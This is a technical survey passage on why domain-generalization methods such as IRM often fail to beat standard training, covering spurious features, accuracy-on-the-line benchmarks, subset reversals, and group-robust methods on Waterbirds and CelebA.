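In the regression problem, which has one spurious feature, two source domains are enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how the number of source domains needed grows with the number of spurious features. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each invariant feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus Gaussian noise. The d_e spurious features have the same form, but their means and noise levels change from domain to domain. The learner has unlimited data from E source domains, but sees the features only after some function has mixed them.

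When the mixing function and φ are both linear, the outcome depends on whether there are more domains than spurious features:

- If E > d_e and the domains meet mild conditions that rule out special coincidences, every φ that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ d_e and the domains' vectors of spurious means are linearly independent, some φ satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower source error than the best invariant predictor. Since IRM minimizes source error among the solutions that satisfy its constraint, its optimum relies on spurious features.

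This can happen with just two source domains and two spurious features, each with independent noise of variance 1. In domain A the features have means 2y and y, and in domain B they have means y and 2y. Each feature's relationship to y changes between domains, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both domains, which satisfies the constraint. It is right 98% of the time on the sources, while a classifier using an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1 would be right only 84% of the time. But in a target domain where the means are −2y and −y, the classifier on the sum is right only about 2% of the time. Adding a third source with means 3y and y would have ruled it out, because the sum there has mean 4y and a different optimal classifier.

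Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more spurious features than any dataset has domains. If so, the optimal solution to IRM's objective would normally use some of those features.

If φ can be any function, even having more domains than spurious features may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a φ that returns only the invariant features in a region around each source domain, and all the features everywhere else. With 100 spurious features and suitably sized regions, fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside the regions, so the penalty is close to zero. In a target domain whose spurious means are far from those of every source, almost all examples fall outside, and the predictor behaves like one produced by standard training. If the target also reverses the spurious features strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on about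 97% of examples. The proof shows that this predictor exists and that IRMv1's objective hardly penalizes it, but doesn't show whether training would find it.

The number of domains needed also depends on the algorithm. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a variant of the linear model, standard training and IRM both fail if the number of domains grows more slowly than the number of spurious features. An algorithm that repeatedly matches feature distributions across domains needs a number of domains that grows only with about the logarithm of the number of spurious features.

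Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, ask how many domains any algorithm would need. They assume that source and target domains are random draws from one distribution over domains. They measure excess error, which is how much worse a classifier does than the best possible one on the mixture of all domains. Suppose there are m possible inputs, the classifiers are flexible enough to label these inputs in every possible way, and E is at least the classifiers' VC dimension (the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way). Then, even with unlimited data from each source domain, the worst-case excess error of any algorithm is at least

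c · min( (m − 1)/(E·h), √((m − 1)/E) ).

Here c is a constant, and h, between 0 and 1, is larger when the domains agree more consistently about the labels. When they agree only slightly more often than they disagree, the square root applies, and halving the bound takes four times as many domains. More data from the same few domains reveals little about other domains, just as asking the same few poll respondents more questions reveals little about everyone else. Wang and colleagues leave c unspecified, so the theorem gives no exact number of domains for any particular benchmark.

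They also trained nine algorithms on Colored MNIST with up to 192 source domains, whose colour mismatch rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the target domain, colour was unrelated to the label. As the number of sources rose from 4 to 192, standard training improved from 67.0% to 74.4%, just below the 75% achievable from shape alone, and IRM improved from 55.0% to 72.9%. But this test is easier than the original because about half of the sources reverse the link between colour and label. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more domains and how much from having more varied ones.

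More optimistic results also depend on how the domains arise. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, 2025) shows that every class of predictors learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable across a family of domains, if the sources are drawn at random from that family. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of source examples a learner needs when an adversary chooses the domains instead. These bounds hold even when a classifier that fits all the sources also fits the target.

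Two source domains can be enough to identify the invariances that hold in every domain, given a strong enough assumption about how domains vary. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes each domain by a parameter, such as the colour mismatch rate. If the distribution changes continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many source domains can share an invariance that fails in other domains. If it changes analytically, meaning that its behaviour over any small range determines its behaviour everywhere, almost any two source domains are enough to identify exactly the invariances that hold in every domain. This version of the result covers inputs and labels with finitely many values. We can't tell from the source data which of these assumptions is true.

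### A penalty of zero without invariance

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST meets the analytic condition, so two source domains are enough to identify shape as the invariant feature, but IRMv1 can still miss it. In an example from the same paper, shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one source domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the target.

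Let the labels be +1 and −1. By symmetry, two numbers describe the predictors that matter here: its output a when shape and colour both indicate +1, and its output b when shape indicates +1 but colour indicates −1. With squared error, the penalty in a domain is zero when φ² and Y·φ have the same average. If colour is wrong at rate β, this condition is

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

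The equation holds at two different values of β only if a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, both are 0, which is useless, or both are 0.8, which is the shape rule we want. If a + b = 1.25, a and b are 0.96 and 0.29, in either order, and the predictor uses colour. All four solutions satisfy the equation at every value of β, so adding more domains of this type does not remove the bad ones.

With a very large λ, IRMv1 picks the zero-penalty solution with the lowest source error. The table compares this solution with standard training and the shape rule. Errors are half the mean squared error.

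| Predictor | a | b | Error, source with 20% | Error, source with 25% | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape rule | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty made the predictor rely on colour more than standard training did, raising the weight on colour, (a − b)/2, from 0.25 to 0.33. True invariance requires the predictor to give the correct average label at each value of φ. The penalty measures only whether rescaling all the predictions by a common factor would reduce the loss, so errors at different values of φ can cancel out.

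The damage in this example is limited because all three predictors still follow shape when the cues disagree and differ only in their confidence. With the original mismatch rates of Colored MNIST, the penalty does lead to the shape rule. When the researchers trained neural networks on the failing version, IRMv1 did about as badly as standard training, although the theory predicted it would do worse.

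Sampling noise also means that exact invariance rarely survives in a finite dataset. In another example with three source domains, shape is wrong 25% of the time in every domain, while colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact rates, the constraint leads to the shape rule. But when the rates shift by at most half a percentage point, as they can through sampling, the constraint leads to a predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate λ avoids this, but no one has a principled way to choose λ from source data.

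Even with a fixed objective, the result can depend on the optimizer. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tried two optimizers on IRMv1, using a version of Colored MNIST. One reached an error of 0.69 on both source and target data, which matches the log loss of always giving each label a 50% chance. The other reached 0.17 on the sources and 0.47 on the target. The reference solution scored 0.22 on the sources and 0.24 on the target, so the better optimizer still fitted the sources too closely, presumably by using colour.

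### Why gradient descent uses features it doesn't need

In Colored MNIST, standard training has a reason to use colour, since shape alone is right only 75% of the time. But networks also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains this by studying tasks that should be easy, where the invariant features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in every domain. The single spurious feature takes only two values in training, is independent of the invariant features given the label, and is not mixed with them in the input.

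In the simplest task of this kind, shape always equals the label (+1 or −1) and colour usually does. The max-margin classifier, the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, ignores colour in this task, however strongly it correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore looked for what real data have that this task lacks, and found two mechanisms, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

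Geometric skew arises because larger datasets are harder to separate. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every example on the correct side with a margin of at least 1. On real images, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the size of these weights grows with the number of examples, perhaps because larger datasets include more unusual cases. Classifying all the animals by shape therefore takes larger weights than using the background for the majority, such as cows on grass, and shape only for the few cows on sand.

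Their theorem makes this precise for linear classifiers on these easy tasks. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority by shape, divided by the size needed to classify everything by shape. If the spurious feature is +1 or −1, its weight w_sp satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, w_sp is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. As r approaches 1, the upper limit on w_sp falls to zero and the classifier stops using the background.

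Statistical skew comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. At the start of training, all examples have about the same influence, so the first steps increase the weight on colour in proportion to how often colour agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees, which is 0.8 if they agree 90% of the time. Later steps should remove this weight, but the gradients shrink as the model fits the data. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, without geometric skew, colour's share of the output relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The share reached after 10,000 units of time therefore halves only once training reaches 100 million units.

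To isolate this effect, they made two copies of each image in a set, one with the spurious feature matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change the geometry of the data, so any difference had to come from the statistics. Networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

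Linear models fail on these easy tasks only when at least one of the two skews is present. The skews need different remedies, because duplicating minority examples until the groups are equal in size would remove the statistical skew but not the geometric one. Both failures are failures of optimization, since a perfect shape rule was available and training either selected another rule or stopped before reaching it.

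### Invariant features that do not help

When a model fails on a target domain, its accuracy alone does not show whether the features or the classifier (the network's last layer) caused the failure. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues use four measurements to separate these causes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*.

| Error measured | What an increase over the row above indicates |
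|---|---|
| Trained model on the sources | Underfitting (this row has no row above, so the whole error counts) |
| Target, with the best classifier for the target alone | The features do not separate the target's classes |
| Target, with the best single classifier for sources and target together | The features separate the classes, but differently in the target |
| Target, with the classifier the model actually learned | A classifier that works everywhere exists, but training did not choose it |

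Suppose the four errors are 2%, 5%, 9% and 30%. The last row accounts for 21 of the 30 points of target error, so better features would help much less than a better classifier. The measurements require target labels, so in domain generalization developers can use them to diagnose a failure but not to prevent one.

Galstyan and colleagues also measured how well a classifier could tell from the features which domain an example came from. Methods such as CORAL and DANN are designed to produce features that hide the domain. On their version of Colored MNIST, where each domain has its own random colours for the digits, every algorithm, including standard training, made the source domains hard to tell apart. Unseen domains remained easy to recognize, and the target error usually exceeded 80%. One method, which penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain, also achieved invariance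 on the unseen domains at one penalty strength, and its target error fell to 9%, the same as its source error. With a stronger penalty, the features also lost information about the label.

The result was different on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals where the task is to detect tumours. The features became about as invariant on a new hospital as on the source hospitals, but this did not lower the error, and the degree of invariance did not correlate with the error. The largest part of the error came from features that no longer separated tumour from healthy tissue in the new hospital.

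Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, froze its features and trained only the classifier. These features made the hospitals easy to tell apart, yet the error on the test hospital was between 7.0% and 8.1%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from random starting weights. From these results they conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. The frozen network did well without invariance, but its pretraining and different architecture could also explain the improvement, and Galstyan and colleagues call the causal link unclear.

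If the features of each class have the same distribution in the sources and the target, a model that makes no errors on the sources makes none on the target either. But this form of invariance can't be verified from source data, because it also depends on the target. Matching only the overall distribution of features would not be enough, since the features of cows in one domain could coincide with those of camels in another.

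Matching feature distributions can also rule out the right feature. In the regression problem above, X₁ has variance 10 in one source and 20 in the other. A method that requires features to have the same distribution in every source would reject X₁, even though X₁ is the feature with a stable relation to Y.

When there are several invariant features, IRM can choose the wrong one even if its assumption is true. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example with two features that each have a stable relation to the label. One has an error of 0.47 in every domain. The other has a slightly lower error in all the source domains, but its error rises to as much as 0.50 in other domains. IRM chooses the feature with the lower source error, even though its worst-case error is higher.

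The causal predictor is also not always the best one. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) compares three classifiers in a simulated problem. The first uses an unstable feature and has an error of at most 4% on the sources but 49% on the target. The second uses only the causes of the label and has an error of 20% in every domain. The third uses only a consequence of the label, and its error is between 3% and 5% in all three domains because the mechanism that produces this consequence happens to stay the same. A developer who insisted on using only causes would have had at least four times the error of the third classifier. To choose the best classifier, the developer needs to know which mechanisms will change in the target.

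### Telling the failures apart

The three kinds of failure call for different responses.

| Kind of failure | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| False assumption | Matching feature distributions when X₁'s variance changes | Knowledge of what will change in the target |
| Failed identification | Two spurious features whose sum looks stable in both sources | More varied source domains, or a stronger assumption that is true |
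| Failed optimization | IRMv1's penalty is zero for a predictor that uses colour | A better objective, optimizer or selection rule |

More examples from the same source domains reduce sampling noise, but they do not correct a false assumption or reveal an invariance that cannot be identified from those domains. Dataset size is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will handle a new domain.

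Model selection can cancel the benefit of a good training method. This happened with IRM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed, where the selection rule left out the invariance assumption used in the training objective.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, concedes that evidence of its superiority over standard training "was limited". Lopez-Paz attributes this to problems of identification and optimization: developers see only some of the possible domains and finitely many examples from each, a label carries only a few bits of information, and the optimization problem is hard. Lopez-Paz still defends the underlying principle. For example, a claim on which newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers independently agree deserves more trust than one that a single source repeats a million times. But this test depends on comparing the right sources, and Lopez-Paz acknowledges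 having no general method for choosing them.

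## Did the benchmarks test the right thing?

A method that removes spurious features can beat standard training only if relying on those features hurts performance in the target domain. Suppose X-rays from the source hospitals carry a marking that often accompanies a disease, and the new hospital uses the same marking slightly less consistently. A model that uses the marking will still beat one that ignores it. The main objection to the negative results is that most benchmark datasets are like this, so the specialized methods could improve little on standard training.

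The harmful kind occurs in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which images of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for tubes can score well on these images but miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. A benchmark reveals this fault only if its target includes enough untreated patients.

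### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that ordinary shifts are mild comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and measured the accuracy of each on ID and OOD test data. For many pairs of datasets, the models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and the relationship was close to a straight line after a change of scale:

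Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ slope · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + offset.

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the differences near 100%. If the slope is 0.7 and the offset is 0, a model with 90% ID accuracy has 81.5% OOD accuracy, and a model with 99% has 94.8%. The models lose accuracy on the new data, but the loss is predictable from their ID accuracy.

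The fit was often very tight. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, R² (the share of the variation the line accounts for) was 0.996. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. On wildlife camera images, it was 0.88 for pretrained models and only 0.54 for models trained from scratch. When Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data, the models moved to different points on the same line.

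This looked like good news for standard training. If the line holds, a developer can choose the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to do best on the target too, as source-domain validation assumes. Many researchers also took the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice, because a model that exploited them would gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy.

Miller and colleagues were more cautious. They argued that researchers should not work only on ID accuracy, partly because under some shifts ID and OOD accuracy were not linearly related. On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on data from the new hospital.

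They also proved a theorem that makes clear what the line depends on. Suppose the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with mean y·μ and the same variance σ² in every direction, where the label y is +1 or −1. In the target, the mean vector μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

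Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/|θ|).

The first term gives the line. The second is small in high dimensions, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any classifier chosen without knowledge of it. With 100,000 dimensions and β/γσ = 0.5, the second term stays below 0.005 with 95% probability. The proof therefore requires a shift that weakens all the useful features by the same factor α and otherwise moves the data in a direction unrelated to the classifier. Reversing the colours in Colored MNIST meets neither condition, because it changes one feature that the classifiers rely on and leaves the other alone. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a line there.

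### When a shift exposes a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues formalize the objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025). They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still generalizes well to the target, so ignoring the spurious ones brings no advantage. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition is that the target must either reverse the spurious correlation or sufficiently reduce its signal relative to its noise.

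An example with two features shows why. In the source, shape equals y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and colour equals y plus independent noise of the same variance. The best linear classifier adds the two and is right 92.1% of the time, while one that uses only shape is right 84.1%. In the target, shape behaves as before, but colour equals r·y plus noise.

| Colour's link to the label in the target | Accuracy with shape and colour | Accuracy with shape only |
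|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (r = 1) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong (r = 0.5) | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Gone (r = 0) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed (r = −1) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The classifier that uses colour performs better until r falls below about 0.41. If r stays at 1 and only the noise grows, using colour hurts performance once its noise variance more than triples. Standard training can therefore beat a method that removes a spurious feature perfectly, even when that feature is much less reliable in the target domain.

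The same example explains the link to accuracy on the line. Among classifiers that give shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight v between 0 and 1, source accuracy rises with v throughout the range, while target accuracy rises until v = r and then falls. If r = 1, the two accuracies rise together, and if r is zero or negative, target accuracy falls as source accuracy rises. If r is between 0 and 1, target accuracy first rises with source accuracy and then falls, so the best classifier for the target uses colour, but less than standard training would.

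Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They conclude that these datasets are misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious features. They also list the few well-specified ones and suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual correlations.

The choice of source domains also affects the results, as it did when Colored MNIST's reversed domain served as a source. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same effect after adding a fourth domain to that dataset. When the added domain had the usual link between colour and label, accuracy on the reversed domain remained far below accuracy on the others. Adding a second reversed domain instead mostly closed the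 gap.

### Subsets where better models do worse

A dataset can show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a four-step method for finding these examples.

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the same ID data, between 710 and 4,200 per dataset, and measure their ID accuracy.
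2. Record which OOD examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for S examples on which the correlation between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. The search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and adds a penalty when they do not sum to S.
4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

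The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a line. Spearman correlation compares only the models' rankings, so it is less sensitive to outliers.

| OOD data | Models | Share of OOD set | Pearson, full set | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 75% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
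| CivilComments | 710 | 50% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 40% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 4,200 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 25% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 2,804 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

(The shares are rounded; the chest X-ray subset, for example, has 55,000 of 71,433 images.) In Salaudeen and colleagues' own results, the Spearman correlation is positive on PACS and hospital 5, so the reversal there may depend on a few unusual models. For these two subsets, this contradicts their statement that their conclusions do not change under Spearman correlation. The chest X-ray result is much more secure, because both correlations are below −0.95 with 40,000 images, or 56% of the set.

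We might expect a search that is free to pick examples to find a reversal anywhere. Suppose two models are tested on 100 OOD examples. Both are right on 60, only the better model is right on 20, only the weaker one is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. If we remove the 20 examples that only the better model gets right, the weaker model wins by 70 to 60 on the remaining 80. This counts as a reversal on 80% of the data, although the weaker model does better on only 10 of those examples.

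The researchers' controls partly address this worry. Random subsets of any substantial size still had a strong positive correlation, so small samples alone do not produce the effect. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples mostly had correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect is not just selecting hard images. The second control is less clean, because some of the hard subsets also had negative correlations, reaching −0.44 on chest X-rays and −0.51 on hospital 5.

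Neither control involves a search, so the models held back for step 4 are the more important check. In the two-model example, a third and fourth model might not make the same errors. In the experiments, subsets chosen with one group of models still showed a negative correlation when tested with another group. On chest X-rays, this held even when the two groups came from different architecture families, though the strength of the correlation changed. So there must be a systematic reason why the weaker models are right on some of the same examples.

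That reason need not be a spurious feature. If an image is mislabeled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong, and the same will happen with new models. Another helpful control would be to run the same search on held-out ID data, where there is no shift, and see how large a reversed subset it finds.

The chest X-ray subset had almost the same proportion of healthy patients as the full set, but a category of pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) was more common, at 68% compared with 61%. Attempts to describe the other image subsets with language models gave inconsistent results. Selecting the images that looked least like the training data did not reproduce the reversal.

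The shares are also easy to misread. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT EECS, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.46 across models shows that better models tend to do worse on a subset, but not that the best model comes last. As the example with two models illustrates, a subset can reverse the ranking even when the two models do equally well on most of its members. The 75% is therefore the size of a group on which the average ranking reverses, and choosing the better model could harm far fewer patients than that.

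### Trade-offs that model selection hides

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals without selecting examples. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), using ten further seeds. For nearly all ten networks, longer training slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy on data from the new hospital.

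The variation in ID accuracy was small, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range of ID accuracy, which made the trade-off obvious. In some cases OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, as in the two-feature example with r between 0 and 1. Inverse correlations also appeared to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, with standard architectures and well-known training methods.

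Earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends vanished, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and widely different OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, one study found no clear trend, another found a strong positive correlation and a third found an inverse correlation. The correlation depends on the sample of models as well as on the shift, so finding a line is weaker evidence that a benchmark is misspecified.

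Their criticism applies to source-domain validation. If a method improves OOD accuracy by giving up some ID accuracy, source-domain validation discards its best networks before anyone tests them on the target. A study that selects models this way can't show that there is no trade-off, because it has removed the models that would have shown one. Teney and colleagues write that the frequency of trade-offs is hard to estimate, and they don't claim that trade-offs are common. They argue that a developer can't assume in advance that ID and OOD accuracy are positively correlated.

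Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope of the line, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024). To fit a mislabelled example, a model has to use some detail of that example other than the feature that determines the true label. Such details, which they call nuisance features, may hardly affect predictions on fresh ID data but can cause many errors in a target domain where they take different values. More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same proportion of wrong labels contains more of them to fit. ID accuracy can then rise while OOD accuracy falls.

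Label noise matters for spurious features too. In Colored MNIST, flipping a quarter of the labels makes shape a weaker predictor than colour. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) asked whether label noise gives specialized methods an advantage. Their analysis indicates that noise worsens the effect of spurious correlations on standard training, which would give those methods a chance to outperform it on noisy data. But they too start from the observation that no clear advantage has appeared on the standard benchmarks.

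### How much of the negative result survives

The objection explains why specialized methods might tie with standard training on most of DomainBed, but not why they fail on Colored MNIST. DomainBed has 31 targets when each domain is held out in turn. Only one, in Colored MNIST, reverses a spurious feature by design without including the reversal in the source domains. That target makes up 1/21 of the overall average, so a method that solved it, raising accuracy from 10% to 73%, would have gained three points on the average, a clear improvement. No method did so under source-domain validation. A well-specified benchmark makes it possible for methods to outperform standard training, but they still need a way to identify the right feature and select the right model.

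CivilComments fits the objection better. It was the clear exception in WILDS, and the audit of benchmarks found spurious correlations in it, according to Stanford HAI. OODSelect also found its largest reversal in text on this dataset. Average accuracy over all comments would have given small groups little weight, unlike worst-group accuracy.

Some researchers also offer a reasonable defence of the existing benchmarks. They argue that a correlation is not spurious if it still holds across a target as a whole. If a developer cares about average accuracy at a similar hospital, a shortcut that works there is useful, and a benchmark that rewards it measures the right thing. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a natural target can preserve a biased correlation, such as one between occupation and gender, and so hide the harm to the people it misdescribes. The two sides disagree about which errors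 matter. An average suits a developer for whom all errors are about equally bad, but it can hide a systematic failure on a small group of patients, or on the rare conversations in which a language model could do serious damage.

The negative results therefore show only that researchers did not demonstrate a reliable gain in average accuracy from specialized methods on the available datasets, with model selection on source data. They don't show that these methods cannot help, because most of those datasets could not have revealed a gain from removing spurious features, and source-domain validation would have discarded some of the models that achieved one. A better benchmark would need a target domain where a known spurious feature changes enough to become harmful, and a score for the examples where it does harm. Its designers would need labelled target data or knowledge of what will change,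 and a developer facing an unknown target has neither.

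## When a method did beat standard training, what assumption held?

Some methods have beaten standard training on a shifted target, in a few cases by more than forty points. Most of them used information that a developer facing an unknown target lacks: labels for the groups where the model would fail, knowledge of which feature would change, or inputs from the target itself. Weight averaging and generative classifiers used none of these, so they are the strongest evidence that a method can beat standard training without information about the target.

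### The developer knows the groups

Group methods require the developer to have already identified the spurious feature. They are usually tested on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, so both datasets have four groups.

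Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the average error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), summing over the n_g examples in g.

If the target contains the same groups in different proportions, a model's error on it is a weighted average of the group errors, which can't exceed the largest of them. A model with 86% accuracy on its worst group therefore has at least 86% accuracy on every mixture of those groups.

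At first, group DRO made little difference. Large networks can fit every training example, which leaves no error in any group for group DRO to prioritize. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with either method. When they stopped training early, the network could no longer fit every example, so reducing error on one group could mean more error on another. Standard training then had high error on the small groups, while group DRO kept their error down and reached worst-group accuracies of 88.3% on CelebA and 86.0% on Waterbirds. The best results for standard training under any of their settings were 41.1% and 60.0%.

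Much of that gap closes when models from standard training are selected the same way. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method and dataset, and selected models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tested simple ways to balance the data, including reweighting, which draws each class or group equally often during training, and subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size. Once the groups are balanced, the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

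The table gives worst-group accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious feature is negation words such as "never". The last two columns are averages over these three datasets and CivilComments, the first with group labels in the validation set and the second with selection by average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average, group labels | Average, no group labels |
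|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Standard training with group labels in the validation set scores 73.5, higher than every method without group labels there, including the three that use them in training. Using group labels only for model selection improves standard training by 15.6 points, while using them only in training adds at most 10.5 points, the gain from group subsampling. Oracle selection had the same effect on Colored MNIST.

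On Waterbirds, subsampling did well with only 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. It did much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI, where the spurious cue, negation words, appears in about 7% of the examples. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic there because it throws away most of the data to remove a cue that affects few examples.

### The right features are already there

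Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that standard training often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognize the birds.

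Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on all the training data.
2. Freeze the featurizer and discard the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every group is the same size, taken from the validation data.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each, because the background and gender cues help on most images. The baseline used no group labels. Compared with the standard training that Idrissi and colleagues selected using group labels, the gains would be about seven points on Waterbirds and nine on CelebA, though the two teams' set-ups differ.

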